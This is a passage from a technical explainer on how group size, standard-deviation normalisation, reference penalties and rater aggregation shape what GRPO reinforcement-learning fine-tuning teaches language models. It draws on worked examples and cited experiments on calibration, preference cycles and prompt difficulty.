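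In the example, the detailed answer gains on the concise one only while vague answers make up more than 40% of the output. With small steps, the detailed answer leads until both reach about 35%. Its share peaks at about 38%, then shrinks as the concise answer takes over. Stopping a run early could leave the detailed answer, which is the Borda winner, in the lead.

Real updates give a weaker guarantee. If the policy were a table with one adjustable number per response, an ordinary gradient step would change each number by the advantage times the response's current probability. The numbers for rare responses would then barely change, while those for common responses would change a lot. Suppose the Condorcet winner has a 1% share and beats each of two common rivals 51% of the time, while one rival always beats the other. The winner's share would fall at first because the stronger rival's share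 would grow much faster. A response that the policy never samples also cannot win any comparisons.

### Three styles that beat one another in a circle

Some contests have no Condorcet winner. Suppose a policy uses three styles, and chance decides which of three equally likely scores a response gets:

| Style | Possible scores | Average | Beats |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 | B in 5 of 9 pairings |
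| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 | C in 5 of 9 pairings |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 | A in 5 of 9 pairings |

For example, A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, while A's 9 beats all three of B's scores.

Steinhaus and Trybuła described such cycles in *On a paradox in applied probabilities* (1959). In *Predictably intransitive preferences* (2018), Butler and Pogrebna recount one of Steinhaus and Trybuła's applications, in which randomly chosen steel bars from batch A could tend to be stronger than those from batch B, B's stronger than C's, and C's stronger than A's. With three independent scores, the lowest of the three win rates can't exceed 61.8%. Butler and Pogrebna give this limit for scores with three equally likely values, but win rates are then multiples of 1/9, so the lowest can be at most 5/9, as in the example.

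People's choices can also form cycles. Butler and Pogrebna asked 100 students to choose between lotteries, two at a time. For one of eleven sets of three, about 60% of the students chose in a cycle. The most common cycle ran opposite to the one win probabilities would produce, so it must have had another cause.

In groups of two, a style's expected advantage is the share of the style it beats minus the share of the style that beats it, divided by nine. If the shares are 50% for A, 30% for B and 20% for C, the expected advantages are +0.011, −0.033 and +0.022. C grows fastest because it beats A, the most common style. Once C is common, B does well because it beats C, and once B is common, A does well because it beats B.

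The policy stays the same only if all three styles are equally common or if it uses just one of them. If it starts from any other mix and takes infinitely small steps, the product of the three shares stays constant and the policy eventually returns to where it started. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) explains that this is the usual behaviour of rock-paper-scissors in evolutionary models.

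Finite steps make the policy spiral outward. An exact update multiplies the product of the shares by (1 + ηĀ(A))(1 + ηĀ(B))(1 + ηĀ(C)). Because the advantages sum to zero, this factor is below 1 unless all three advantages are zero. Each style in turn comes closer to disappearing. *On incremental deployability* (2018) shows that another common multiplicative update also fails to settle at the equal mix, although the average of the policies over time approaches it. In actual training, one style would eventually stop appearing in the samples. The cycle would then break, and the stronger of the two remaining styles would take over. Chance would determine which style survives.

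Boone and Piliouras (2019), in *From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann*, prove a more general result for zero-sum contests with any number of options, assuming infinitely small steps. If some equilibrium uses every option, almost every starting mix keeps returning close to its starting point. Otherwise, any option that no equilibrium uses dies out, as the losing answers do when there is a Condorcet winner.

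The drift in the example is slow. Near the equal mix, a full circuit takes about 98/η updates, or nearly 1,000 if η is 0.1. A training run might therefore show only a gradual shift from one style to another, and the shift would not appear in the average reward, because every mix averages 5.

In a very large group, a style's expected advantage depends only on its average score, so the three styles tie and there is no systematic drift among them. If every score for A were 0.1 higher, very large groups would select A, but pairs would still cycle because the order of the scores would not change. Intermediate sizes also favour frequent small wins, as described in the previous section. For example, starting from an equal mix, groups of three give B an average advantage of +0.04 and A −0.04, because B usually scores above average and occasionally scores very low. Subtracting the group mean without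 rescaling gives a tie at every group size.

But a larger group does not remove the cycle if the reward is a win rate, as in Wang, Li and colleagues' method for images. A style's average reward is then its Borda score against the policy, which favours whichever style beats the common ones. Cycles also require either scores that vary by chance or a judge whose pairwise verdicts can be circular, because fixed scores would put all responses in a single order.

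*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) deliberately uses a preference model that can represent cycles. In its simplest form, the model turns each response into an arrow in a plane, and the angle between two arrows determines which response wins. If three arrows are 120 degrees apart, each response beats one of the others and loses to the other, a cycle that a single score per response could not represent. The full model uses three such planes for different aspects of quality. In each plane, the trainer averages each response's results against the rest of its group. It then normalises the three averages separately and takes their weighted sum.

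With groups of eight, this method reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval, compared with 41.9% for GRPO with a Bradley–Terry reward model of the same size. The comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from representing cycles, because the method also normalises several aspects of quality separately and adjusts their weights when one begins to dominate.

### Where the reference penalty stops the policy

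So far nothing has held the policy back. GRPO's optional penalty for drifting from a reference model can stop the process at a mixture of responses. Vojnovic and Yun work out these *stationary policies*, which are policies that GRPO would leave unchanged. If β is the weight of the penalty, every response that a stationary policy still produces satisfies

π(y) · Ā(y) = β · (π(y) − π_ref(y))

The left side is the rate at which winning comparisons raises the response's probability, and the right side is the rate at which the penalty pulls it back toward the reference. Vojnovic and Yun write the same condition as

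π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − Ā(y)/β)

This is a fixed-point equation, because Ā(y) on the right depends on the policy π being solved for. It also implies that Ā(y) is less than β. With groups of two and a penalty weight β of 0.04, every response that keeps a nonzero probability wins less than 52% of its comparisons against the policy, counting ties as half.

For a question with only two possible answers, the equation has an explicit solution. Let γ be the better answer's chance of winning minus its chance of losing, and let s be its probability under the reference model. In groups of two, its final probability is

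½ · (1 − β/γ + √((1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ)s))

If the better answer wins 55% of the time, γ is 0.1. With β = 0.04 and s = 0.5, the better answer's probability ends up at 0.84, whereas it would reach 1 without the penalty.

For very large groups, Vojnovic and Yun find that the margin γ no longer matters. The better answer's final probability is

(2β²s + 1 + √(1 + 4β²s(1 − s))) / (2(1 + β²))

which gives 0.9996 here. But their derivation counts only the difference between the two answers as a source of variance, so it holds only if each answer always gets the same score. In that case the better answer would also win every pair, which makes γ equal to 1, and groups of two would give 0.98.

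A 55% win rate is possible only if scores vary, and this variation still contributes to the standard deviation in a large group. With normally distributed errors that produce the same win rate, the final probability in a very large group is about 0.90. A larger group still favours the better answer more strongly, but by much less than the formula implies.

### How this differs from ordinary RLHF

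Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in its standard form maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Its solution is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Statisticians call this *logarithmic pooling*, because it adds the reward, divided by β, to the logarithm of the reference probability. It depends on the size of the reward gap between responses, whereas GRPO with groups of two depends only on how often each response wins.

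GRPO also has a different penalty. Its formula correctly estimates the standard KL divergence when the policy has not moved since sampling, but Vojnovic and Yun show that the formula's gradient is that of the reverse divergence, in which the reference and the policy swap roles. The reverse divergence mainly penalises the policy for rarely giving responses that the reference often gives, and does little to stop it from giving a rare response much more often.

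The difference is largest when the better answer starts out rare. This table again uses a 55% win rate and a penalty weight of 0.04:

| Probability under the reference | Pairs, GRPO's penalty | Very large group, GRPO's penalty | Pairs, standard KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 90% | 92% |
| 1% | 61% | 78% | 11% |

With GRPO's penalty and groups of two, the better answer ends up with probability at least 1 − β/γ, or 60% here, as long as the reference gives it a nonzero probability. An answer that is rare under the reference stays fairly rare with the standard penalty.

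These results describe an idealised version of GRPO. Vojnovic and Yun ignore clipping, on the assumption that training steps are small, and they assume that the policy exactly maximises the objective for each prompt. A language model can't adjust the probability of every response independently, because the same parameters produce all of them. The equation also describes only the policies at which training can stop, and doesn't establish that training reaches them.

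For pairs, the exact updates described earlier converge if the steps are small, even when the styles form a cycle. The penalty constantly pulls the policy toward the reference, which damps the circling. If the reference uses A, B and C for 50%, 30% and 20% of responses and β is 0.04, the policy settles at about 40%, 26% and 34%.

### Nash learning from human feedback

A resting point of this kind can also be the explicit goal of training. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people would prefer the first. They look for the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent:

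max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side can do better by changing its policy. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent. If there is a Condorcet winner, the policy always gives that response. In the three-style cycle, it uses each style a third of the time.

Mixing responses can be useful when people disagree. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three groups of almost equal size have preferences that form a cycle when combined. A reward model scores one response slightly higher, so maximising the reward selects only that response. A tiny change in the group sizes switches the choice to another response. The equilibrium gives each response a probability close to a third, and these probabilities change only slightly when the group sizes do.

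Like GRPO, the practical version penalises distance from a reference model. Munos and colleagues prove that the contest with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies as the quantal response equilibrium from economics. GRPO with groups of two shares the reward part of this contest, so replacing its penalty with the standard KL divergence would make its stationary policy match the equilibrium of a contest with half GRPO's penalty weight. The weight is halved because GRPO's payoffs run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1.

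Munos and colleagues note that methods of this kind can circle an equilibrium even when the average of their past policies approaches it. Storing and sampling from many past language models would take a lot of memory and compute, so their algorithm, Nash-MD, instead has the policy compete against a blend of itself and the reference model. They prove that the latest policy converges to the equilibrium when the policy can adjust each response's probability separately.

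They tested the idea on summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. A policy trained against a blend with a weight of 0.125 on the reference beat one trained purely against itself in 59% of comparisons, and one trained only against the reference in 84%. They did not tune each method separately and present the experiment as an illustration, so the 59% result is only weak evidence for blending.

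### Training with no penalty

Vojnovic and Yun took their value of 0.04 from the default in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library. The current documentation, *GRPO Trainer*, lists a default of zero, so the software does not load a reference model. It cites several studies that found the penalty unnecessary and adds that leaving it out saves memory and time.

The penalty is also off by default in verl's *Config Explanation*, but a comment beside the setting recommends turning it on for GRPO with a weight of 0.001. EasyDeL, another training library, still uses 0.04. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty has little effect in the two-answer example, where the better answer would end up with a probability of 0.995 instead of 0.84.

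When the penalty is exactly zero, the two-answer formula reaches 1. In the idealised model, an answer that wins 51% of its comparisons eventually replaces the other completely, as one that wins 99% does, but more slowly. When preferences form a cycle, even a tiny positive penalty would bring the policy to rest near the equal mix, but without one the policy circles until one style disappears.

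## When one chance outcome or one rater scores the whole group

Errors that arise separately for each response tend to cancel as the group grows. Other noise affects the whole group, for instance when the trainer scores every forecast on the same event, or when one person rates all the answers to a prompt. If this shared noise adds the same amount to every score, as when a rater is generous, subtracting the group mean removes it. If it changes which responses score higher, adding responses doesn't help, because they all depend on the same event or the same person.

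### Forecasts scored on the same outcome

Suppose a policy forecasts an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Half of its responses put the probability at 0.70 and half at 0.99. Once the outcome is known, the trainer gives each forecast a *log score*, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast assigned to that outcome.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
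|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | −0.36 | −1.20 | −0.61 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | −4.61 | −1.39 |

The log score is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecast of the true probability has the best expected score. The honest forecast of 0.7 therefore scores better on average than a forecast of 0.99, but it scores worse whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. When a group consists of one of each, GRPO gives the 0.99 forecast an average advantage of +0.40, so overconfident forecasts become more common.

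The 0.99 forecast resembles the reckless style described earlier. GRPO discouraged that style when the group was large enough because each response had its own outcome, but even 1,000 forecasts of one event share a single outcome. The table gives the average advantage of the 0.99 forecast, and its second row covers a hypothetical case in which the trainer can score each forecast on a separate event with the same 70% chance.

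| | G = 2 | G = 4 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one outcome for the whole group | +0.20 | +0.32 | +0.40 |
| GRPO, a separate outcome for each forecast | +0.20 | +0.15 | −0.25 |
| Centring only, in either case | −0.19 | −0.29 | −0.39 |

In pairs, it makes no difference whether the forecasts share an outcome. In larger groups, separate outcomes eventually lead GRPO to favour the honest forecast, while a shared outcome strengthens the push toward overconfidence.

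As with the reckless style, centring alone gives the right correction only on average. In 70% of mixed groups the 0.99 forecast scores 0.35 higher, and in the other 30% it scores 3.40 lower. Drawing more forecasts of the same event doesn't make the larger corrections more frequent.

### Each outcome weighted by one over its spread

Bereket and Leskovec derive a general formula for this bias. Let p be the true probability, and let r(f, 1) and r(f, 0) be the rewards for a forecast f when the event does and doesn't happen. The policy's average rewards in the two cases are μ₁ and μ₀, and the typical standard deviations within a group are σ₁ and σ₀. In a large group, the expected advantage of f is approximately

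p · (r(f, 1) − μ₁) / σ₁ + (1 − p) · (r(f, 0) − μ₀) / σ₀

Without the two divisors, this would be the true advantage. Dividing by the standard deviation weights each outcome by the inverse of its reward spread. In the example, σ₁ is 0.17 and σ₀ is 1.70, so the outcome in which overconfidence is penalized gets a tenth of the weight of the other. As a result, GRPO trains the policy as if the event had a 96% chance of happening.

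The bias also feeds on itself. Under a proper scoring rule, a small change to an honest forecast must gain as much on average from one outcome as it loses from the other. It follows that when the policy's forecasts cluster tightly around f, the ratio σ₀/σ₁ is close to f/(1 − f), and

odds that GRPO trains toward = true odds × odds of the current forecast

If the policy forecasts 0.70 (odds of 7 to 3), GRPO pushes it toward 0.84 (odds of 49 to 9). Once it reaches 0.84, the target becomes 0.93, and the target keeps moving toward certainty. Honest forecasts are stable only when the true probability is 0.5.

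This argument applies to any smooth proper scoring rule. Bereket and Leskovec conjecture that the problem is general and find the same bias in simulated advantages for the *Brier score*, the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Their simulations used groups of 1,000, so the bias does not come from small samples. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) derives the same weighting for image generators trained on uncertain rewards. It suggests dropping prompts whose rewards vary little, using more discriminating reward models or changing the divisor.

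### Overconfidence in trained models

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the prediction on artificial data. They generated 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, each with its own randomly chosen rate of "yes" answers. The model was a table that learned which of 99 probabilities, from 0.01 to 0.99, to report for each category. With GRPO, it learned to report 0.01 for every category with a rate below 0.5 and 0.99 for every category above 0.5. Without division by the standard deviation, its forecasts matched the true rates.

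The second test used laboratory data from an experiment with a version of CRISPR, a gene-editing technology, that turns down the activity of one gene at a time. Bereket and Leskovec trained the language model Qwen3-4B to predict whether turning down a given gene would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in the cell. Each training step used 512 questions with four responses each. They tested the model on genes that were not turned down in any of the training examples.

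The researchers measured *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened. Accuracy counts only whether a forecast was on the correct side of 50%.

| Method | Calibration error, artificial data | Accuracy | Calibration error, CRISPR | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 75% | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 75% | 0.036 | 68% |
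| RLOO | 0.002 | 75% | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 75% | 0.038 | 67% |

A developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. The forecasts also became worse at ranking cases. In the CRISPR test, a randomly chosen positive case received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen negative one 69% of the time with GRPO and 72% with the other methods. Clipping was not the cause, since changing the clipping threshold hardly affected the artificial-data results and all four CRISPR runs used clipping.

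The CRISPR comparison is somewhat unfair to GRPO. Bereket and Leskovec chose the checkpoint with the best validation reward for the other three methods and used the same step for GRPO, whose validation reward had started falling much earlier. Stopping GRPO earlier might have limited the damage but would not have removed the bias.

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to questions with more than two possible outcomes. If q(k) is the true probability of outcome k and σₖ is the spread of scores when k happens, GRPO with a large group trains toward probabilities proportional to q(k)/σₖ. This makes forecasts more extreme if the likelier outcomes have smaller spreads. Otherwise it can flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another. Suppose three outcomes have true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, but the policy's forecasts vary most for the first,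 giving spreads of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The target becomes 33%, 40% and 27%, which wrongly makes the second outcome the most likely.

Even with two outcomes, the target can be too moderate at first. If the policy forecasts 0.30 when the true probability is 0.70, the odds formula gives a target of 0.50. As the policy's forecast rises, the target rises too and eventually exceeds 0.70.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on an agent that searches dated news articles before forecasting. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, with groups of sixteen on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better) on later events.

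| Reward used in training | With the division | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.763 | 0.673 |
| Log score | 0.779 | 0.687 |

The untrained model scored 0.731, so training with the division made the forecasts worse than no training. The share of forecasts whose most likely outcome was correct did not differ significantly. The forecasts had become too extreme, as in the two-outcome experiments. Some of the difference in the first row comes from unusable answers, of which there were 121 with the division and 3 without it. In the second row, unusable answers were about equally rare with and without the division. The predicted distortion appeared even though these agents gathered different evidence in different attempts, which the theory leaves out.

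### When each response has its own outcome

When an agent predicts its own success, the noise in the outcome can be shared by the whole group or separate for each attempt. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter agent to state at each step how likely it was to complete its task. In the offline version, eight responses to each recorded situation shared its result, so no group contained both a success and a failure. In the online version, the agent made six fresh attempts at each task, each with its own result.

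In offline training on simulated shopping, models trained with RLOO ranked successes above failures 80% and 88% of the time in two runs, compared with 61% and 68% for GRPO. This fits the analysis above, because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The evidence is weak, though, because these runs rewarded the order of the confidence levels instead of using a proper scoring rule, and because GRPO with a Brier reward reached 86% in a separate experiment.

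The online runs used centring alone and reduced calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12. Much of that gain came from learning that success was rare. On household tasks, the agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. Hathidara did not test the division online, so these results don't show whether separate outcomes would have made the division safe.

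A related problem arises when a model can decline to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) studies models that receive a required accuracy c in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −c/(1 − c), so answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance of being right exceeds c. With a target of 90%, the penalty is 9. A model with a 70% chance of being right should decline, because answering would average −2. But in a group of one answer and one refusal, the answer scores higher 70% of the time, so GRPO encourages the model to answer, as it would for any chance above 50%, whatever the target.

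The size of the penalty affects the advantages only when a group contains correct answers, wrong answers and refusals. A larger group is more likely to contain all three, because each response is right or wrong independently of the others. If a policy is right 50% of the time, wrong 30% and declines 20%, all three appear in 36% of groups of four and 77% of groups of eight. But He and colleagues found that such groups were rare in training and became rarer as it went on.

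They removed the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise have dominated the updates. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions a 4-billion-parameter model declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 68% to 81%. This accuracy was still short of the 90% target, but the behavior of the model trained with GRPO hardly changed with the target.

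### One rater for each group

A rater can play the same role as a chance outcome. Suppose 60% of raters give answers in style X a score of 1 and answers in style Y a score of 0. The other 40% give X a score of 0 and Y a score of 5. Y has the higher average, 2.0 against 0.6. For each group, the trainer picks one rater at random to score all the responses. If the policy uses the two styles equally often, X's average advantage is:

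| | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.10 | +0.16 | +0.19 | +0.20 |
| Centring only | −0.35 | −0.53 | −0.61 | −0.70 |

GRPO reinforces X at every group size. A rater who prefers Y by 5 points produces the same advantages as one who prefers it by 1, so only the number of raters on each side matters. As X becomes more common, the advantages shrink, but they don't change sign.

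Unlike more responses, more raters would help if the trainer averaged their scores before normalising. Y would come out ahead in 64% of groups with two raters scoring every response, and in 92% with five. Taking a majority vote among five raters would instead put X ahead in 68% of groups, up from 60% with a single rater. Developers therefore make a substantive choice when they decide how to combine ratings, before GRPO receives any reward. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) trains with GRPO on human ratings and compares five ways to resolve disagreement, including majority vote.

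The trainer could also assign a different rater to each response. X's advantage would then be −0.37 in very large groups, because GRPO would compare average scores. But differences between harsh and generous raters, which cancel when one person scores the whole group, would add noise.

### Personalised GRPO

The conflict between the two sides disappears if the policy knows whom it is answering, since it can then give X to some users and Y to others. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, designed a version of GRPO for this situation. They argue that ordinary normalisation favours dominant preferences. Their method, P-GRPO, sorts users into clusters and keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of all the rewards seen so far in each cluster. A response to a user in cluster c gets

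Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ_c) / σ_c

The main test asked models to predict which of several films a person would watch next, given a short profile and viewing history. With Qwen3-8B and ten clusters based on age, sex and occupation, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Normalising by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
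| Variational Preference Learning, which infers hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only P-GRPO's gain over GRPO was statistically significant. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit, which suggests the clusters captured real differences. The size of the gain is less certain, because another comparison in the paper, also with Qwen3-8B, gives 65.8% for P-GRPO and 63.8% for GRPO with four films to choose from.

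The paper's explanation for the gain is not fully convincing. In its example, three clusters of users are satisfied by 90%, 10% and 50% of responses, and GRPO's advantages have average sizes of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. Wang, Peters and colleagues state that P-GRPO corrects this imbalance. But if each cluster has a single success rate, its long-run standard deviation equals that of a large group of responses, so the formula above gives P-GRPO's advantages the same average sizes.

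The improvement more likely comes from using a divisor that no longer depends on the group being scored. Within a cluster, a chance outcome that spreads the scores widely no longer loses weight. The change would also remove the forecasting bias for any cluster whose running statistics had settled.

P-GRPO does not make strong preferences count for more than weak ones. If the two kinds of rater formed two clusters but the prompt did not reveal which kind would score the answer, dividing by each cluster's spread would again make a 5-point preference count the same as a 1-point one. X would keep its advantage of +0.20. The method helps minorities by letting the policy answer them differently. This requires a description of the user and clusters that stay meaningful over time. Wang, Peters and colleagues also warn that personalised answers may increasingly reflect users' existing views.

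### Majority rule or strength of preference

Letting the majority win is defensible because, when only the order of two scores counts, no rater can gain by exaggerating. With centring alone, a rater who prefers X by 1 point could report a gap of 10, and if the whole majority did so, X would have the higher average. The minority could then report a gap of 50. Ignoring the size of the gap also means that nobody has to decide whether one person's 5 points mean as much as another's.

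GRPO fully protects against exaggerated scores only when the group is a pair. In a group of three, a rater whose honest scores are 0, 0.5 and 1 can raise the best response's advantage from +1.22 to +1.41 by lowering the middle score to 0. Exaggeration still can't push an advantage above √(G − 1), where G is the group size, but this limit rises as groups get larger.

Other rules that ignore magnitude have similar strengths and weaknesses. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates each rater's preferences separately and combines them using medians. When the features of a response can vary independently, the result depends essentially on the sign of each median, so a rater who exaggerates in the right direction does no harm. But *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) analyses a repeated setting in which each rater wants their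 own report to be the median. The reports converge on a common value that may differ from what any of the raters believe.

Raters can also influence results without exaggerating. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that people who understand how a reward model combines preferences can change the outcome through the labels and comparisons they supply. It also warns that averaging can erase rare but important preferences.

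One reason to count how strong preferences are is that users can lose benefit when strength is ignored. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as *distortion*, the best achievable average benefit to users divided by the average benefit from the trained policy. If the scores in the example measure real benefit, always answering in style Y gives an average of 2.0 and always using style X gives 0.6, so majority rule, which picks X, has a distortion of about 3.3. *MixDPO* (2026) notes that methods designed for diverse preferences still generally assume that everyone's preferences are equally strong or reliable.

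The loss is smaller when raters are inconsistent. People with a weak preference sometimes choose the other option, while people with a strong one rarely do, so how often they choose each option partly reflects how strong their preference is. *Distortion of AI Alignment* uses this to prove less pessimistic bounds than those for raters who always choose the option they prefer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater with a 1-point preference for X would choose it 73% of the time, and a rater with a 5-point preference for Y would choose Y 99% of the time. Y would then win 56% of comparisons, and GRPO would reinforce it even in groups of two.

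Independent noise therefore partly offsets the effect of sharing a rater, but only when the strongest preferences are also the most consistent. Asking people directly how much a difference matters avoids that assumption but brings back the incentive to exaggerate. The hypothetical payments Whitfill and Slocum collected have this weakness because a rater could name a larger amount at no cost.

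## Hard and easy prompts, common and rare correct answers

An automatic checker removes scoring errors and disagreements between raters, but group size still affects what the policy learns. A small group often contains only right answers or only wrong ones, which leaves nothing to compare. Group size also changes how much hard and easy prompts count in training, and it may change which of several correct answers become more common. Let the reward be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let p be the policy's chance of answering a given prompt correctly.

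### Silent groups

If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero. The probability of such a *silent group* is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

The first term is the chance that all G answers are right, and the second is the chance that all are wrong. For a prompt that the policy solves 10% or 90% of the time, the sum is 0.82 in groups of two, 0.43 in groups of eight and 0.19 in groups of sixteen, as in the earlier brevity example.

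Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems that records how often the model Llama-3.1-8B solved each one in 64 attempts.

| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

On 11.2% of the problems, the model's 64 attempts either all succeeded or all failed, and Bay and Yearick conclude that these problems give no learning signal at any group size. That figure is probably too high. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 64 attempts 53% of the time, so larger groups would sometimes include a success on problems the model never solved here.

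Silent groups become more common as the policy gets better at answering its prompts. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 prompts in groups of eight, giving each prompt its own adjustable success rate. The share of silent groups rose towards 100% during the run and closely followed the formula.

A group whose answers all receive the same reward can still change the policy if training penalises drift from a reference model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) ran GRPO on 190 problems that a small Qwen model had solved in either all or none of 512 attempts. The advantages vanished, and the penalty dominated the update.

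### Replacing silent groups

A common remedy is to discard silent groups and sample new ones. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, calls this *dynamic sampling*. The trainer draws prompts, samples 16 responses to each, and discards every group in which all or none of the responses are correct. It continues until the batch has 512 prompts, each with both correct and incorrect responses.

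Adding this change raised a 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 42% to 50%. This was the largest gain among the five changes tested, but this change was added last, and the gain might have been different in another order. Each training step needed more responses, but the model needed fewer steps, so total training time did not increase much.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects that this method biases training towards prompts of middling difficulty, because it discards most groups from hard and easy prompts. But those groups would have contributed nothing to the update. If every group in the batch counts equally, replacing them with mixed groups divides the average update by the overall share of mixed groups, which is the same factor for every prompt. Resampling therefore makes the update larger and less noisy without changing the prompts' relative weights,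 so ordinary GRPO has the same bias towards middling prompts.

In groups of two, resampling a prompt until it produces a mixed group would multiply the average update by 2 for a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and by about 50 for one it solves 1% of the time. Reinforce-Ada's own method moves in this direction by drawing more responses to harder prompts.

No sampling method helps when the policy has no chance of success. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that choosing prompts carefully can only direct effort to ones that already provide a gradient.

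### How much each prompt counts

The average over all groups, silent and mixed, shows what GRPO maximises at each group size. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, derive it by considering one response at a time. If s of the other G − 1 responses are correct, this response gets one of two advantages:

- b = √((G − 1 − s)/(s + 1)) if it is correct
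- a = −√(s/(G − s)) if it is wrong

The response's average contribution to the update is its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability, averaged over everything the policy might have written. Correct responses contribute b∇p, because their probabilities add up to p. Wrong ones contribute a∇(1 − p) = −a∇p. The total is (b − a)∇p.

The number s follows a binomial distribution, so averaging over it gives

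average update = w(p) · ∇p

w(p) = Σ C(G − 1, s) · p^s · (1 − p)^(G − 1 − s) · (b − a)

where the sum runs from s = 0 to s = G − 1, and C(G − 1, s) is the number of ways to choose which s responses are correct. The weight w(p) is the exchange rate between prompts: it determines how much a small gain in the success rate on one prompt is worth compared with the same gain on another.

In a group of two, b − a equals 1 − 0 when the other response is wrong and 0 − (−1) when it is right, so the weight is 1 at every difficulty and GRPO maximises the plain success rate. The table gives the weights for larger groups.

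| Policy's success rate | G = 2 | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | Very large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.62 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 2 |
| 10% or 90% | 1 | 1.69 | 2.33 | 2.85 | 3.33 |
| 1% or 99% | 1 | 1.73 | 2.61 | 3.73 | 10.05 |
| Approaching 0% or 100% | 1 | 1.73 | 2.65 | 3.87 | no limit |

The last column is 1/√(p(1 − p)), the slope of 2 arcsin √p. GRPO with very large groups therefore maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate.

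Liu and colleagues call the extra weight on very hard and very easy questions a *question-level difficulty bias* and attribute it to dividing by the standard deviation. This bias also depends on group size, as the table shows. Every mixed pair has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the division doubles all the advantages and gives no prompt extra weight. In groups of four, very hard and very easy prompts count at most 7% more than a prompt that the policy solves half the time. They count up to 43% more in groups of eight and up to twice as much in groups of sixteen.

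Hard prompts do not necessarily dominate training despite their extra weight, because ∇p is usually small for them. If a single log-odds parameter controls the success rate p, ∇p equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a success rate of 50% and about 0.01 at 1%. The average update is then 25 times as large for the 50% prompt as for the 1% prompt in groups of two, and 18 times as large in groups of eight.

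Bay and Yearick estimate that, on Big-Math, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total gradient with centring alone and 24.7% under GRPO with very large groups. In their simulated run with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% with centring alone and 17.0% under GRPO, so most of the increase seen with very large groups was absent.

Measurements from language-model training also show a mild tilt toward hard prompts in groups of eight. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) tracked 901 prompts through five GRPO runs with groups of that size. In groups with both right and wrong answers, dividing by the standard deviation multiplied advantages by an average of 2.84 on the hardest prompts, 2.66 on learnable ones and 2.43 on easy ones. For such groups, this factor must be between 2 and 3.02.

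### Does group size affect only the variance?

We can use these weights to test the claim by Wu and colleagues that group size affects only the variance of the update. As explained earlier, the claim is correct with centring alone. Zhou and colleagues found that with eight responses, the error was already close to that of a method that uses the true expected reward.

With the division, the claim is false for groups larger than two. Increasing the group size from two responses to sixteen nearly doubles the weight on a prompt that the policy solves 1% of the time, relative to one it solves half the time, and no single learning rate can undo this change.

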